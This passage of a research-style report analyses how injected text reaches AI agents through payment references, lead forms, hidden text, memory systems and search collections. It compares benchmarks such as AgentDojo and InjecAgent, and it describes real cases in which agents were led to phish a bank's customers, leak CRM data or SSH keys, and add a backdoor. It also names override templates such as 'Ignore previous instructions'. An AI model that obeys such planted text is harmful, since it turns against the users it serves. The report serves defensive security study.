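Length and format rules affect P(survives) because they determine what the database stores. Changes the agent's tool makes later affect P(read) because they determine which words enter the context window. A length limit blocks text that is too long, but it only adds work for an attacker who can write something shorter.

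### How much a field can hold

| Field | Maximum characters | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Reference on a UK Faster Payment | 18 | Plain text |
| Remittance information on a UK Faster Payment (optional) | 140 | Plain text |
| Reference on a UK Bacs payment | 18 | Plain text |
| Remittance text on a euro (SEPA) transfer | 140, though payment schemes may allow more | Letters, digits, spaces and ten punctuation marks, unless banks agree to accept others |
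| Description on a Salesforce sales-enquiry form | 42,000 (reported) | Free text |

Faster Payments is the UK's system for near-instant transfers, and Bacs handles batch payments such as salaries. The UK figures come from Open Banking's *Domestic Payment Message Formats*, which matches the fields in an app's payment request to those in the underlying payment message. The 18-character limit already existed in 2016, when Payments UK complained in *Enhanced Data Crucial in Maintaining the UK Payment System as World Leading* that payers had to send any fuller explanation separately, often by post or email.

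A payment form may accept more text than the payment can carry. An app can submit a 35-character reference, and if that is too long, the bank decides whether to reject the request or cut the text. According to ClearBank's *Faster payments*, the bank accepts account holders' names of up to 140 characters but shortens any over 35 before sending them on. A tester who checks only the form's limit could therefore overestimate how much text arrives.

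EU law requires the remittance field in euro transfers to allow 140 characters, as Better Regulation's *Annex Technical Requirements (Article 5)* (2012) sets out. The European Payments Council's *Quick Response Code*, a guideline for payment QR codes, limits free text to 140 characters and a structured reference to 35.

A single SMS holds 160 characters in the basic alphabet. Limits on social media posts, calendar events and GitHub issues vary between platforms and can change, so it's safest to measure them. A tester can submit harmless text in numbered blocks and note the last number in the tool output. This also reveals any truncation by the tool, which the platform's documentation wouldn't cover.

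### AgentDojo's attack text in a payment reference

Some of AgentDojo's banking tests put planted text in the subject line of an incoming payment, which anyone who sends the user money can write. The benchmark's standard attack, a template called "important message", has 260 fixed characters, not counting line breaks, the names of the user and the model, or the attacker's goal. The fixed part alone is more than 14 times the Faster Payments limit for a reference and nearly twice the SEPA limit.

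Filling in the names and the goal makes the template longer. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls against written policies, prints one completed text of about 530 characters. The goal alone is about 235 characters, so it would exceed 140 even without the template. In that test the text is in a bill, a file with plenty of room. But AgentDojo pairs every attacker's goal in the banking suite with every user task, so the same goal also goes into the payment subject line.

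The template also contains angle brackets and an exclamation mark, which are not in the basic SEPA character set listed in XMLdation's *Latin Character Set*. Banks can agree to support more characters, although the ECB's *Focus on special characters* (2023) quotes a general rule that fields processed by computers must keep to the Latin set. ClearBank accepts these characters in a UK reference. The template would therefore be too long for either a UK reference or an ordinary SEPA transfer, and its characters would also make it fail in the SEPA transfer.

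A success rate measured with this text in this slot describes a message that an ordinary payment couldn't carry. However, the slot may still be dangerous, because an attacker could use a shorter text. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested three shorter templates, with these results for GPT-4o across the whole benchmark:

| Template | Fixed characters | Room for the goal within 140 | Attack success rate |
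|---|---|---|---|
| Important message | 260 | None | 47.7% or 57.7% |
| InjecAgent | 96 | 44 | 5.7% |
| Ignore previous instructions | 47 | 93 | 5.4% |
| TODO | 6 | 134 | 3.7% |

The paper gives two different scores for the first template, in separate tables. The lower one is probably right, since the paper reports that choosing the best of the four templates for each case adds about ten points, and that combination scored 57.6%.

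On these figures, the only template that worked well in 2024 was too long for a 140-character limit, but more recent evidence suggests that such a limit is not a good defense. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) compared AgentDojo's text with shorter requests on ten of the benchmark's tasks and three current models. AgentDojo's text had no effect in any of the 40 runs per model.

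In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the planted text is in the subject line of the friend's payment. AgentDojo's planted text is about 370 characters long in this task because the goal is short. Lia and Dipta also tried a 129-character message in which the friend asked for the refund to go to a relative's account. Gemini 3.8 Flash sent the money to that account in two of four runs. Without its one exclamation mark, the message would be valid in a SEPA transfer.

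Across all ten tasks, messages of this kind worked in 24 to 34 of 40 runs, depending on the model. Short instructions unrelated to the user's task worked much less often, succeeding seven times on GPT-5.6 luna and never on the other two models. A text's relevance to the task therefore seems to matter more than its length.

These results don't show how often a stranger's payment would succeed. The sender in the refund task is a friend whom the user has already decided to repay, and there were only four runs. The totals also include bills, calendar events and shared documents. Lia and Dipta told the agents never to ask anyone for confirmation, which removes a check that many real assistants have.

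An 18-character reference leaves much less room. A UK sort code and account number take up 14 digits, which leaves four characters for any instruction about them. The account number in AgentDojo's attacks has more than 20 characters and wouldn't fit. An attacker may be able to split an instruction across several payments, but this doesn't always work. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide and Inject* that agents often followed split instructions when long filler text surrounded the fragments, but never without the filler.

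A length limit might also make an agent less likely to follow text that fits. Attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-4o, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker controls a large share of the tool output. One short reference in a long list of transactions would make up a much smaller share of the output.

Payment limits also restrict what an agent can send out. In another AgentDojo attack that *NOMOS* describes, the agent creates a transfer of $0 and puts the user's scheduled transactions in its subject line. A real payment reference could hold very little of that data, and the European Payments Council's guideline sets a minimum amount of €0.01. These limits lower P(takes effect), so testing on a simulated bank without them would overestimate it.

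Debenedetti and colleagues suggested in 2024 that limiting the length or format of planted text would make the benchmark's attackers more realistic.

### Short text in a real bank assistant

Security researchers at Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents, manipulated a real bank's assistant by sending a customer €0.02 with planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again.

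Blue41 doesn't give the length of the text. If the payment was an ordinary SEPA transfer, as the currency suggests, the text was probably no longer than 140 characters. To send the payment, the attacker needed only the account details and two cents. The bank already had a prompt injection filter, but the text looked too much like normal transaction data for the filter to catch it.

Blue41 recommends, among other defenses, leaving the description out of the context window unless the user's question requires it. This would work if the user asked for the total spent in March, but not if they asked what a particular payment was for.

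### ForcedLeak and a field with plenty of room

ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, used a much larger field. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* and ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) both report that the description field on the sales-enquiry form accepted up to 42,000 characters. They seem to be repeating a figure from Noma Security, which discovered the weakness.

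The exact limit makes little difference. The planted text, which Willison reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, has about 400 characters, less than 1% of the reported limit. It would have fitted in a 500-character field, but not in a payment reference.

The attacker needed no account and only had to find a company that used Web-to-Lead, the Salesforce feature that saves submissions from a public form in the company's customer database. An employee then had to ask Agentforce about the new lead, which is an ordinary request in a sales team. The Hacker News reported that the expired domain that received the stolen data was available for as little as $5.

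Noma compared the form's fields before choosing the description field, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Defenders can also compare the fields on their own forms. A name or telephone number usually needs far less room than a description, so a short limit on those fields does not inconvenience genuine customers.

According to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, Noma made its report on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce was enforcing its list of trusted addresses for Agentforce by September 8. That fix lowers P(takes effect) but leaves P(placed) and P(survives) unchanged. A shorter description field would have stopped this text only if the limit were below about 400 characters, which would also cut off many real enquiries.

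### Typed fields

A typed field accepts only one kind of value. In the payment messages that Open Banking describes, the amount is a number, the currency is a three-letter code, and the date must be a real business day. An outsider can influence these values but can't fit a sentence into them. A typed field rejects any value of the wrong kind, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack the way a filter does.

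Many systems store fields labeled "phone number" or "order number" as ordinary text, though, so a tester should try entering letters in them.

Typed fields also don't prevent text in one field from imitating another field. A tool usually turns a whole record into one block of text before passing it to the model. If a comment contains text that looks like an author field, the model may mistake it for the real one. Forkast reports that researchers used this weakness to make coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, treat the author of a GitHub comment as one of the project's maintainers.

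According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, the attack succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The strict version of CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each value came from, reduced this to zero, but the other defenses still let through between 22.2% and 50% of attacks. A permission check that uses GitHub's own record of the author should be unaffected, since it doesn't rely on the model to work out who wrote the comment.

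### Why browser sanitizers leave sentences alone

Websites have long had to defend against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker submits a script where the site expects text, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page containing it. A sanitizer removes scripts and other elements that can run code but keeps the text and harmless formatting. Some sites instead encode special characters, so the browser displays the code without running it.

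Both methods let plain sentences through because a browser can't execute them. For example, if a support ticket contains a script followed by a sentence asking the reader to forward the latest invoice, the sanitizer deletes the script and keeps the sentence. An agent might follow that sentence, so a company can sanitize every field correctly and still have no protection against prompt injection.

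Sanitization can block the last step of an attack. ForcedLeak's planted text relied on an HTML image link to send data out. If Salesforce had stripped HTML from the description, the agent might still have followed the rest of the text, but the leak would have been less likely.

A model can also undo the effect of a format rule. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of an assistant at the security firm's own bank. The assistant displayed some HTML in its answers without encoding it. SEPA's character set keeps the angle brackets that HTML needs out of payment references. The researchers got around both this rule and the 140-character limit with two one-cent transfers, from which the assistant could reassemble the code. The code could then act within the customer's logged-in banking session.

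The evidence for this route is incomplete. The researchers were wary of sending many such transfers through a live banking system, so in their recorded demonstration the user's request repeated some of the instructions. They also got the code to run from a PDF invoice, but the customer had to upload the file and ask the assistant to add the payee.

The firm reported the problem on July 13, and two days later the bank appeared to be encoding all HTML in the assistant's answers. This was a better fix than stricter rules for payment references, which would have left the PDF route open.

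### When the model and the person see different text

The invoice contained white text on a white background. A person would see a blank area, while software that extracts text from the file would pass the words to the model. Differences like this can arise on several surfaces:

| Text | What a person sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| White text on a white page | Nothing | The words, if the tool extracts text; nothing, if it takes a screenshot |
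| HTML comment | Nothing, on the displayed page | The comment, if the tool returns the page's source; nothing, if a converter drops it |
| Invisible characters | Normal text or an empty space | Extra characters, unless the software removes them |
| Terminal line followed by a code that erases it | Nothing | The line, if the tool captures the raw output |
| Long text that the tool cuts | All of it, in the original application | Only part of it |

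Hidden text matters most when a person is supposed to check the material first, because that check offers little protection if the agent receives text the person can't see. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent using a public issue that contained text designed to avoid notice. Once a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent added a backdoor to the software.

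If a converter discards styling when it turns a page into plain text, the model receives white or tiny words as normal text. A converter that keeps only what a browser would display removes those words. Neither kind removes an instruction in plain view.

Truncation can defeat an attack by accident. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) planted text in programs that an agent examined with Ghidra, a tool that turns compiled programs back into readable code. Ghidra cuts strings off at 2,048 characters, so when the planted text was longer, the model received only part of it and the attack failed.

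But truncation isn't a reliable defense, because the result depends on where the cut falls. Debenedetti and colleagues found that planted text worked best near the end of a tool's output, with success rates of up to 70% on GPT-4o. A tool that keeps only the beginning of a long document would remove text planted near the end, but it could also make a passage from the middle the last thing the model reads.

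A tester can find these differences by repeating the random-string check in both hidden and visible positions, and by comparing what the application displays with the raw tool output. They should repeat the comparison after software updates, since a new converter or a higher length limit could let through text that the old version removed.

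## Whether the agent ever reads the planted text

An outsider's text can sit in a mailbox or shared drive for years without affecting anything. It can affect an agent only after a tool call brings it into the agent's context window, an event called exposure. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) places exposure at the first step where the context contains the tool output with the planted text. Testers can find this step in a run's log without judging what the model noticed.

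### Stored, read and followed

Many agents keep notes between sessions in a memory system, which shows clearly how storage, exposure and success differ. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added planted text to one tool output in an agent's first session. They then checked whether the memory system kept the text, whether it brought the text back during later tasks, and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. These are the results for the model GPT-5.6 Luna, with planted text that the researchers had not tuned:

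| Memory system | Kept the text (share of runs) | Text back in context (share of later tasks) | Agent acted on it, when in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% |

Graphiti stored at least part of the planted text in nearly every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored an exact copy, but its search returned short facts extracted from the session, none of which included the planted text. A defender who searched only the database could have overestimated the danger.

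A fuller memory also lowers exposure, because the planted text competes with more stored text for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into memory before a set of mixed tasks, Letta retrieved the planted text in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. A benchmark that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the exposure of an agent that has been in use for months.

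Lia and Dipta directly recorded whether the agent read the planted text in 33,814 runs, and it did in 53.4% of them. Agents followed the text in 20.4% of the runs where they had read it. In 0.2% of the other runs, their actions matched it anyway, presumably by coincidence. The overall success rate was therefore about 11%. The exposure rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because in 195 of the 206 scenarios the researchers added a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails.

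### How similarity search ranks documents

An agent with access to thousands of documents can't read them all, so a search tool picks a few. One common method compares texts by meaning:

1. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. When the agent searches, the same model turns the query into a vector.
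3. The system calculates the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and each document's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

4. The K documents with the highest scores enter the context window, where K is a small number such as 5 or 10.

A score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. The vectors in this invented example have only three, which measure how much a text is about expenses, travel and account security. An employee asks how to claim back a train fare, and the query's vector is (4, 3, 0).

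| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for claiming rail fares | (3, 3, 0) | 0.99 |
| How to fill in an expenses form | (4, 1, 0) | 0.92 |
| Booking trains for work | (1, 4, 0) | 0.78 |
| Planted text asking for a password file | (1, 0, 4) | 0.19 |

If K is 3, the three ordinary documents enter the context window and the planted text stays out.

To be retrieved, the planted text would have to score higher than the third-best ordinary document, which scored 0.78. That threshold depends on how well the company's own documents match the question. There is no threshold if the collection has fewer than K ordinary documents, so in a test with three harmless files and a K of 5, the agent is certain to see the planted text.

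### Planted text in 11 search collections

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, published in January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested whether planted text could rank high enough to be retrieved from 11 realistic, public search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious item and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. Their attacker knows the query and can send text to the embedding model through its public interface, but can't see the other documents.

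Without tuning, the malicious item never reached the top five in any collection. But it used a generic instruction unrelated to the queries, much like the password text in the example, so the result applies only to off-topic text. A plausible email about train fares with an added instruction would be much closer to the query, even without tuning.

When the researchers put a short tuned prefix in front of the same instruction, the search nearly always returned it. A prefix of five to ten tokens was enough on seven of the collections. Two harder collections, MS MARCO and ArguAna, needed about 15 tokens, which typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. Repeating the query in front of the instruction worked less well, succeeding only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

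The quality of the competing documents affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best ordinary document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A company with several good documents on a subject is therefore somewhat harder to attack through questions about that subject.

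Tuning a prefix cost from $0.21 to $0.76 per target query, depending on the commercial embedding model. The researchers found all eight embedding models they tried vulnerable, including large commercial ones, but they compared the eight on only one collection, of financial questions.

Chang and colleagues then tested whole agents on a user's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company emails. They wrote ten questions that the user might often ask and planted one email for each. In a multi-agent workflow, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code and leaked the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. The success rate was over 80% according to the paper's abstract, but averaged exactly 80% in its results table.

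The result depended heavily on the workflow. When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, it ran the attacker's code in at most 4% of trials. The researchers suggest that in the larger workflow, the agent that ran the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how current models would behave. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer, because the embedding model ranks the emails before the agent reads any of them.

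The study also compared emails that the search had to find with instructions placed directly in the context window. In the workflow with several agents, direct placement succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the best version that went through the search. That version included the user's question, which may have made the email look more relevant to the agent as well as to the search tool. In a test of self-spreading emails on GPT-4o-mini, direct placement did better, at 83% against 64%. A test that skips retrieval can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success rate, because an attacker who needs the search to find a text will write it differently.

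Retrieval stops a careless attacker who sends everyone the same generic instruction, but it protects much less against someone who can predict a question and is willing to spend a few cents on it.

### What the attacker must guess

An attacker who tunes text for a search tool has to know or guess which embedding model the tool uses. In the same study, text tuned on the smallest Qwen model surfaced only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model, while text tuned on OpenAI's model surfaced 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Keeping the choice of model secret might help a little, but an attacker could try the most popular models.

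The attacker also has to predict the query. Rewording the user's question lowered the success of tuned text by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Agents often reword questions before they search, sometimes heavily. In the test of self-spreading emails, this rewording meant that emails repeating the user's question were retrieved only 56% of the time with GPT-4o, while the tuned emails were still retrieved every time.

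Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of a query an attacker needs to know. They planted five documents per query and counted the query as exposed if at least one reached the top ten results. Of 162 longer queries about scientific claims, 39.5% were exposed when the documents contained two randomly chosen words from the query, and 89.5% when they contained four. These queries averaged almost 11 usable words, so four words was about 40% of the query.

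Those results come from a search that combined keyword matching with an older method of comparing meaning. With a modern embedding model and the full query, exposure reached 100%. Short queries are easier to guess. In a second collection, queries averaged only about 2.5 usable words, so guessing two words often meant guessing the whole query.

Suppose the attacker has prepared text for questions that make up a share s of everything people ask the agent, and the search returns the right text with probability r when one of those questions comes up. If the questions are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies, with s × r as the chance of exposure for each question. With invented values of 20% for s and 95% for r, the chance of at least one exposure is 19% for one question and 88% for ten. Preparing text for ten common questions would cost about $2 at the lowest price above, so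 money is hardly an obstacle. The attacker's main problem is knowing what people ask. Guessing this is easy for a shop's support assistant, whose customers ask about refunds and deliveries, but harder for an agent that only a company's engineers use.

### Filtering pages before the model reads them

A search tool can also check documents before it passes them to the model. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that scores the top 100 search results. Each score combines the page's relevance with signs of search manipulation and instruction-like text. The filter withholds pages that score above a fixed threshold and replaces them with the next results until it has ten pages.

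The researchers built four kinds of malicious page for each of 300 queries and checked whether each page was among the ten that the model would read. They measured any loss in the quality of ordinary search results on a clean copy of the collection, using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Search method | Exposure without filter | Exposure with filter | nDCG without filter | nDCG with filter | Clean pages wrongly withheld |
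|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.59% |
| Older meaning-based method (LSA) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.65% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.62% |

This is a large reduction in exposure for a small loss in search quality. A simpler filter that looked only for search manipulation reduced exposure about as much but lowered nDCG by 0.111 on average. Another simple filter, which looked only for instructions, had little effect on search quality but left exposure at 42%.

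The test was easier than real use would be, though, because the filter was developed using examples of all four kinds of page and the attacker never adapted to it. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test a modern embedding model. Planted requests that resembled ordinary questions were harder to catch, and in one category half of them still got through the combined search. The filter did little harm on average, but it could still repeatedly withhold one publisher's pages.

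The study also doesn't show that the filter prevents harm. In a follow-up with 104 malicious pages and two small models, the researchers couldn't confirm any case in which a model followed the planted text, even without the filter. The filter did remove 83 of the 104 pages from the context, but this is evidence only about P(read). If models are more likely to follow the requests that resemble ordinary questions, the filter would reduce harm by less than it reduces exposure.

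Combining keyword and meaning-based search may also help, but the evidence is mixed. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, a simple combination blocked every attack that used pairs of documents tuned against the embedding model. But when Sung and colleagues put the full query in their planted documents, a combined search returned at least one planted document for every scientific query. A combined search may stop text that exploits the embedding model while still returning text that contains the query's words. Chang and colleagues didn't test their attack against a combined search.

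Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that repeat too much of the query. A rule that rejected only near-complete copies of the query removed all the documents containing it in full, but stricter versions could sharply reduce the quality of ordinary searches. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a good answer often repeats most of the question's words.

### Exposure without a search

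Similarity doesn't matter if the user asks for the newest messages. A request to summarize the last ten emails covers all ten, whatever their subject. Chang and colleagues criticize tests that rely on such requests because the requests guarantee that the agent will read the planted text. But people do make these requests, and any sender whose message is delivered can be at the top of an inbox for a while.

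An email stays among the newest N messages until N more arrive, which takes about N/μ days if the user receives μ messages a day. The chance that the agent reads it follows roughly the same formula as for a forum post that moderators later remove, with N/μ in place of T, the time the post stays up. If the user asks once a day for a summary of the last ten emails, the chance is about 18% for someone who gets 50 emails a day and 86% for someone who gets five. An agent that summarizes everything since the previous summary will read the email regardless of how many others arrive.

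Tools can also return fields that nobody asked for. When an agent fetches a web page, the output may include the page's title, its link text and metadata that a browser doesn't display. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested instructions in each of these and in the body text, with 30 trials per position. The small model Qwen2.5 7B leaked data in all 30 trials for the title, link text and body, and in 29 for the metadata. The position of the instructions barely mattered, though a stronger model would probably have resisted more often.

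Web agents also come across planted text on pages they open during a task, and testers can easily confuse exposure to that text with what the agent does next. *ANGLER* (2026) measures how often an agent engages with planted web content and how often the attack then succeeds. For pop-ups, the rates were 52.4% and 17.1%. Engagement doesn't measure exposure, because an agent may read a pop-up and ignore it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with planted content at most 2.3% of the time across four types of attack, but that figure doesn't show how often the content was in its context window.

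### Tasks that don't require the planted text

A benchmark can plant text on a page the agent visits without giving the agent a reason to read it. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, plants text in the descriptions of issues on the code-hosting site GitLab. In one task, the user asks the agent to post a comment on an issue saying that work is under way. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that an agent can do this without reading the description.

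If the description is on the page in front of the agent, it may still enter the context window. That counts as exposure, but the agent could ignore the text and still finish the task. If the agent goes straight to the comment box and the description is out of view, the agent may never be exposed to it. A low attack success rate could therefore reflect the design of the task rather than the model's resistance.

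Nikolić and colleagues changed the task so that the right comment depended on whether the issue mentioned a critical loss of data, which meant the agent had to read the description. They also wrote stronger attacks and less suspicious issue titles, because the original attacks no longer worked on recent models. With these changes, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. We can't tell how much of this came from the new task, because Nikolić and colleagues made all the changes at once.

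An agent that doesn't need outsiders' text is also easier to protect. Nikolić and colleagues propose a defense that replaces every part of a page that outsiders can write with a labeled placeholder. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a separate model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The main agent therefore never reads the planted text, and none of the strengthened attacks succeeded.

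Agents with this defense performed about as well as agents without it on 100 tasks across ten test websites. Half of the tasks required information from outsiders' text. The cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Some GitLab tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name, which the user had to approve before the agent saw it. The defense also depends on correctly labeling which text is trusted. When the researchers wrongly marked the issue description as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded. A false answer can still mislead the agent, for example by making it choose the wrong project.

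### Separate counts for each stage in LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the public email contest, recorded separately whether the assistant retrieved each email, whether a defense flagged it, whether the assistant called the mail tool, and whether the message had the right destination and content. In the first phase, the assistant retrieved all but about 9,000 of 371,000 submissions.

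That rate may overstate how often a stranger's email would reach an assistant, because on two of the contest's four levels the user asked for the newest emails, which always included the attacker's. The other two levels used a search, so all the retrieval failures must have come from them. The retrieval rate on the search levels would be about 95% if they received half of the submissions, and about 76% if they received a tenth.

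Entrants also had help that a stranger would lack. They knew the subject of the user's question, such as a named project, and how the search worked. After each attempt, the website showed them whether the assistant had retrieved their email, and there was no penalty for failed attempts. The search returned ten emails from a small synthetic set, so an entrant's email would have faced much less competition than in a real mailbox.

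The later stages were much harder. This table follows the retrieved emails, with percentages of the top row:

| Outcome | No defense flagged the email | A defense flagged the email |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Destination also correct | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| Content also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

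More than four-fifths of all the tool calls came from emails that a defense had flagged, which confirms what the contest's overall totals suggested. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off for attackers, because wording that gets past a detector is less likely to make the assistant act.

Part of the gap also comes from a defense that changed the emails' formatting but didn't flag anything, so every email it processed counts as unflagged. On the levels with more emails, almost no attacks succeeded against the smaller model, Phi-3, with this defense, perhaps because the model couldn't handle the formatting. Those failures lower the rate in the unflagged column but aren't evidence about detection.

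The contest was hard even when the assistant was certain to read the email. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier failed an average of 157 times on the first level, where the assistant always read the email, and 46 times on the third, where it read the email only if a search retrieved it. Teams may have reused what they learned on the first level, so the lower number doesn't show that a search helps attackers. But for entrants who knew the subject and could retry without penalty, getting the email into the context window was a small part of the work.

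## Which benchmark slots an outsider could write to

LLMail-Inject recorded whether the assistant retrieved each email, but most benchmarks insert the planted text at a fixed position, called a slot, and measure what the agent does next. We can learn about outsiders from such a test only if an outsider could have written in that slot. That depends on both the field containing the slot and the user's request, because the request determines whose text the tool fetches.

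### How planted text gets into the tool output

To build *InjecAgent*, a test of tool-using agents, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) searched 330 simulated tools from earlier work for those that return content an attacker could change, and found 17. For each one, GPT-4 drafted a user request and a template of the tool's reply, with a placeholder for the attacker's instruction, and the researchers corrected the drafts. Combining the 17 user cases with 62 attacker instructions gave 1,054 tests.

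The researchers considered who controls each field. In a review of a doctor, the placeholder is in the text of the review, not in the reviewer's name or rating. For emails, they told GPT-4 not to put it in the sender or recipient address, and to choose the body over the subject line because a subject might be too short.

However, each test begins by giving the model a record of a supposed tool call whose result already contains the planted text, so P(placed), P(survives) and P(read) all equal one. The planted text also usually fills the whole field, which Zhan and colleagues list as a limitation because a real attacker might hide an instruction inside a genuine review.

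AgentDojo simulates a mailbox, a bank account and other services, where the agent chooses its own tool calls. Some of the simulated data contains placeholders for planted text. For each user task, the benchmark stores the correct sequence of tool calls and fills only the placeholders that those calls would return. An agent that makes the correct calls will therefore read the planted text, but one that makes different calls may miss it. Debenedetti and colleagues say that third parties could realistically control the placeholder positions.

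AgentDojo's attacker is in one respect weaker than a real outsider might be, because it can't move planted text toward the end of a tool's output, where such text works best. An outsider can sometimes do this, for example when a tool sorts items by date or name.

### InjecAgent's slots

The *InjecAgent* paper names 11 of the 17 slots. The access classes in this table are judgments that assume the user's request stays as written.

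| Slot | What the user asks for | Class | Who could write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product review on Amazon | Reviews of a product | Open submission | Strangers, if anyone can post |
| Review on Teladoc | Good reviews of a named dentist | Open submission | Strangers, if people who aren't patients can post |
| Event name in a shared calendar | Whether a named person is free | Delivery to an address | Strangers, if that person's calendar adds their invitations |
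| Body of an email | The latest email from a named research partner | Relationship required | The partner |
| Note in Evernote | The user's latest note about a budget | Membership required | People who share the user's notes |
| Task description in Todoist | Completed tasks on an audit | Membership required | People who share the user's tasks |
| Text of a web page | A recipe on a named site | Owner only | The site's owner |
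| Post on Twitter | One post by a named account | Owner only | The account's owner |
| Profile on Twitter | A named account's profile | Owner only | The account's owner |
| Profile on GitHub | A named account's details | Owner only | The account's owner |
| Product description on Shopify | Details of a particular laptop | Owner only | The shop |

A stranger can write to three of the 11 slots if a setting or posting rule allows it. Another three have a prerequisite, and only the owner can write to the other five.

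Whether an outsider can write to the email slot depends on what the user requests. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email, but this user asks for the latest message from a research partner's address. The attacker would have to be the partner, take over the partner's account, or forge the address and get past the mail filter. If the user had asked for the newest email from anyone, strangers could write to the same field.

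An attacker can also own the account. As with a new website, the hard part is then getting the user to ask about it. *InjecAgent* assumes the agent reads the attacker's text, setting P(read) to one.

The calendar slot is ambiguous for a different reason. The directions to GPT-4 name the attacker as Amy Watson, who also owns the calendar in the printed example. The intended attacker may therefore be an acquaintance who shares a calendar with the user. A stranger could still write an event name there by sending Watson an invitation, if her calendar accepts invitations from everyone.

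The *InjecAgent* paper's account of its own slots fits the table better than a later description of the benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of attacks from malicious tools, which would mean a stranger couldn't write to any of the slots. But a tool that returns a stranger's review unchanged isn't malicious.

Zhan and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how hard it would be for an attacker to reach each slot. Every slot appears in 62 tests, so the ratings translate directly into shares of the score:

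| Difficulty of access | Slots | Tests | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as an Amazon review) | 4 | 248 | 24% |
| Medium | 6 | 372 | 35% |
| High (such as an Evernote note) | 7 | 434 | 41% |

The paper doesn't report success rates by difficulty, and they can't be worked out from the overall rate. In the basic version of the test, a GPT-4 agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 23.3% of all cases, or about 246. The four easy slots contain 248 cases, so the attack's success rate in those slots could be anything from zero to 99%.

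The choice of slots probably affects a benchmark's results. Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly an attack's success was associated with the user case, which includes the slot, and with the attacker's instruction. For attacks that harm the user directly, the association was 0.28 for the user case and 0.18 for the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For data theft, it was 0.31 for the user case and 0.20 for the instruction.

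Attacks also succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost any text, such as a post on Twitter, than in restricted ones, such as an event name. The paper gives three examples of unrestricted fields, all in the owner-only class, while the event name, which a stranger might be able to write, is restricted. The success rate for fields that strangers can write to may therefore be lower than the published rate. But a few examples are weak evidence, and reviews, which strangers can write, are probably unrestricted too.

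### AgentDojo's slots

The AgentDojo paper counts its tests by suite, not by who could write to each slot, so the next table lists representative slots without totals.

| Slot | Suite | Class | Who could write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in the user's inbox | Workspace | Delivery to an address | Strangers |
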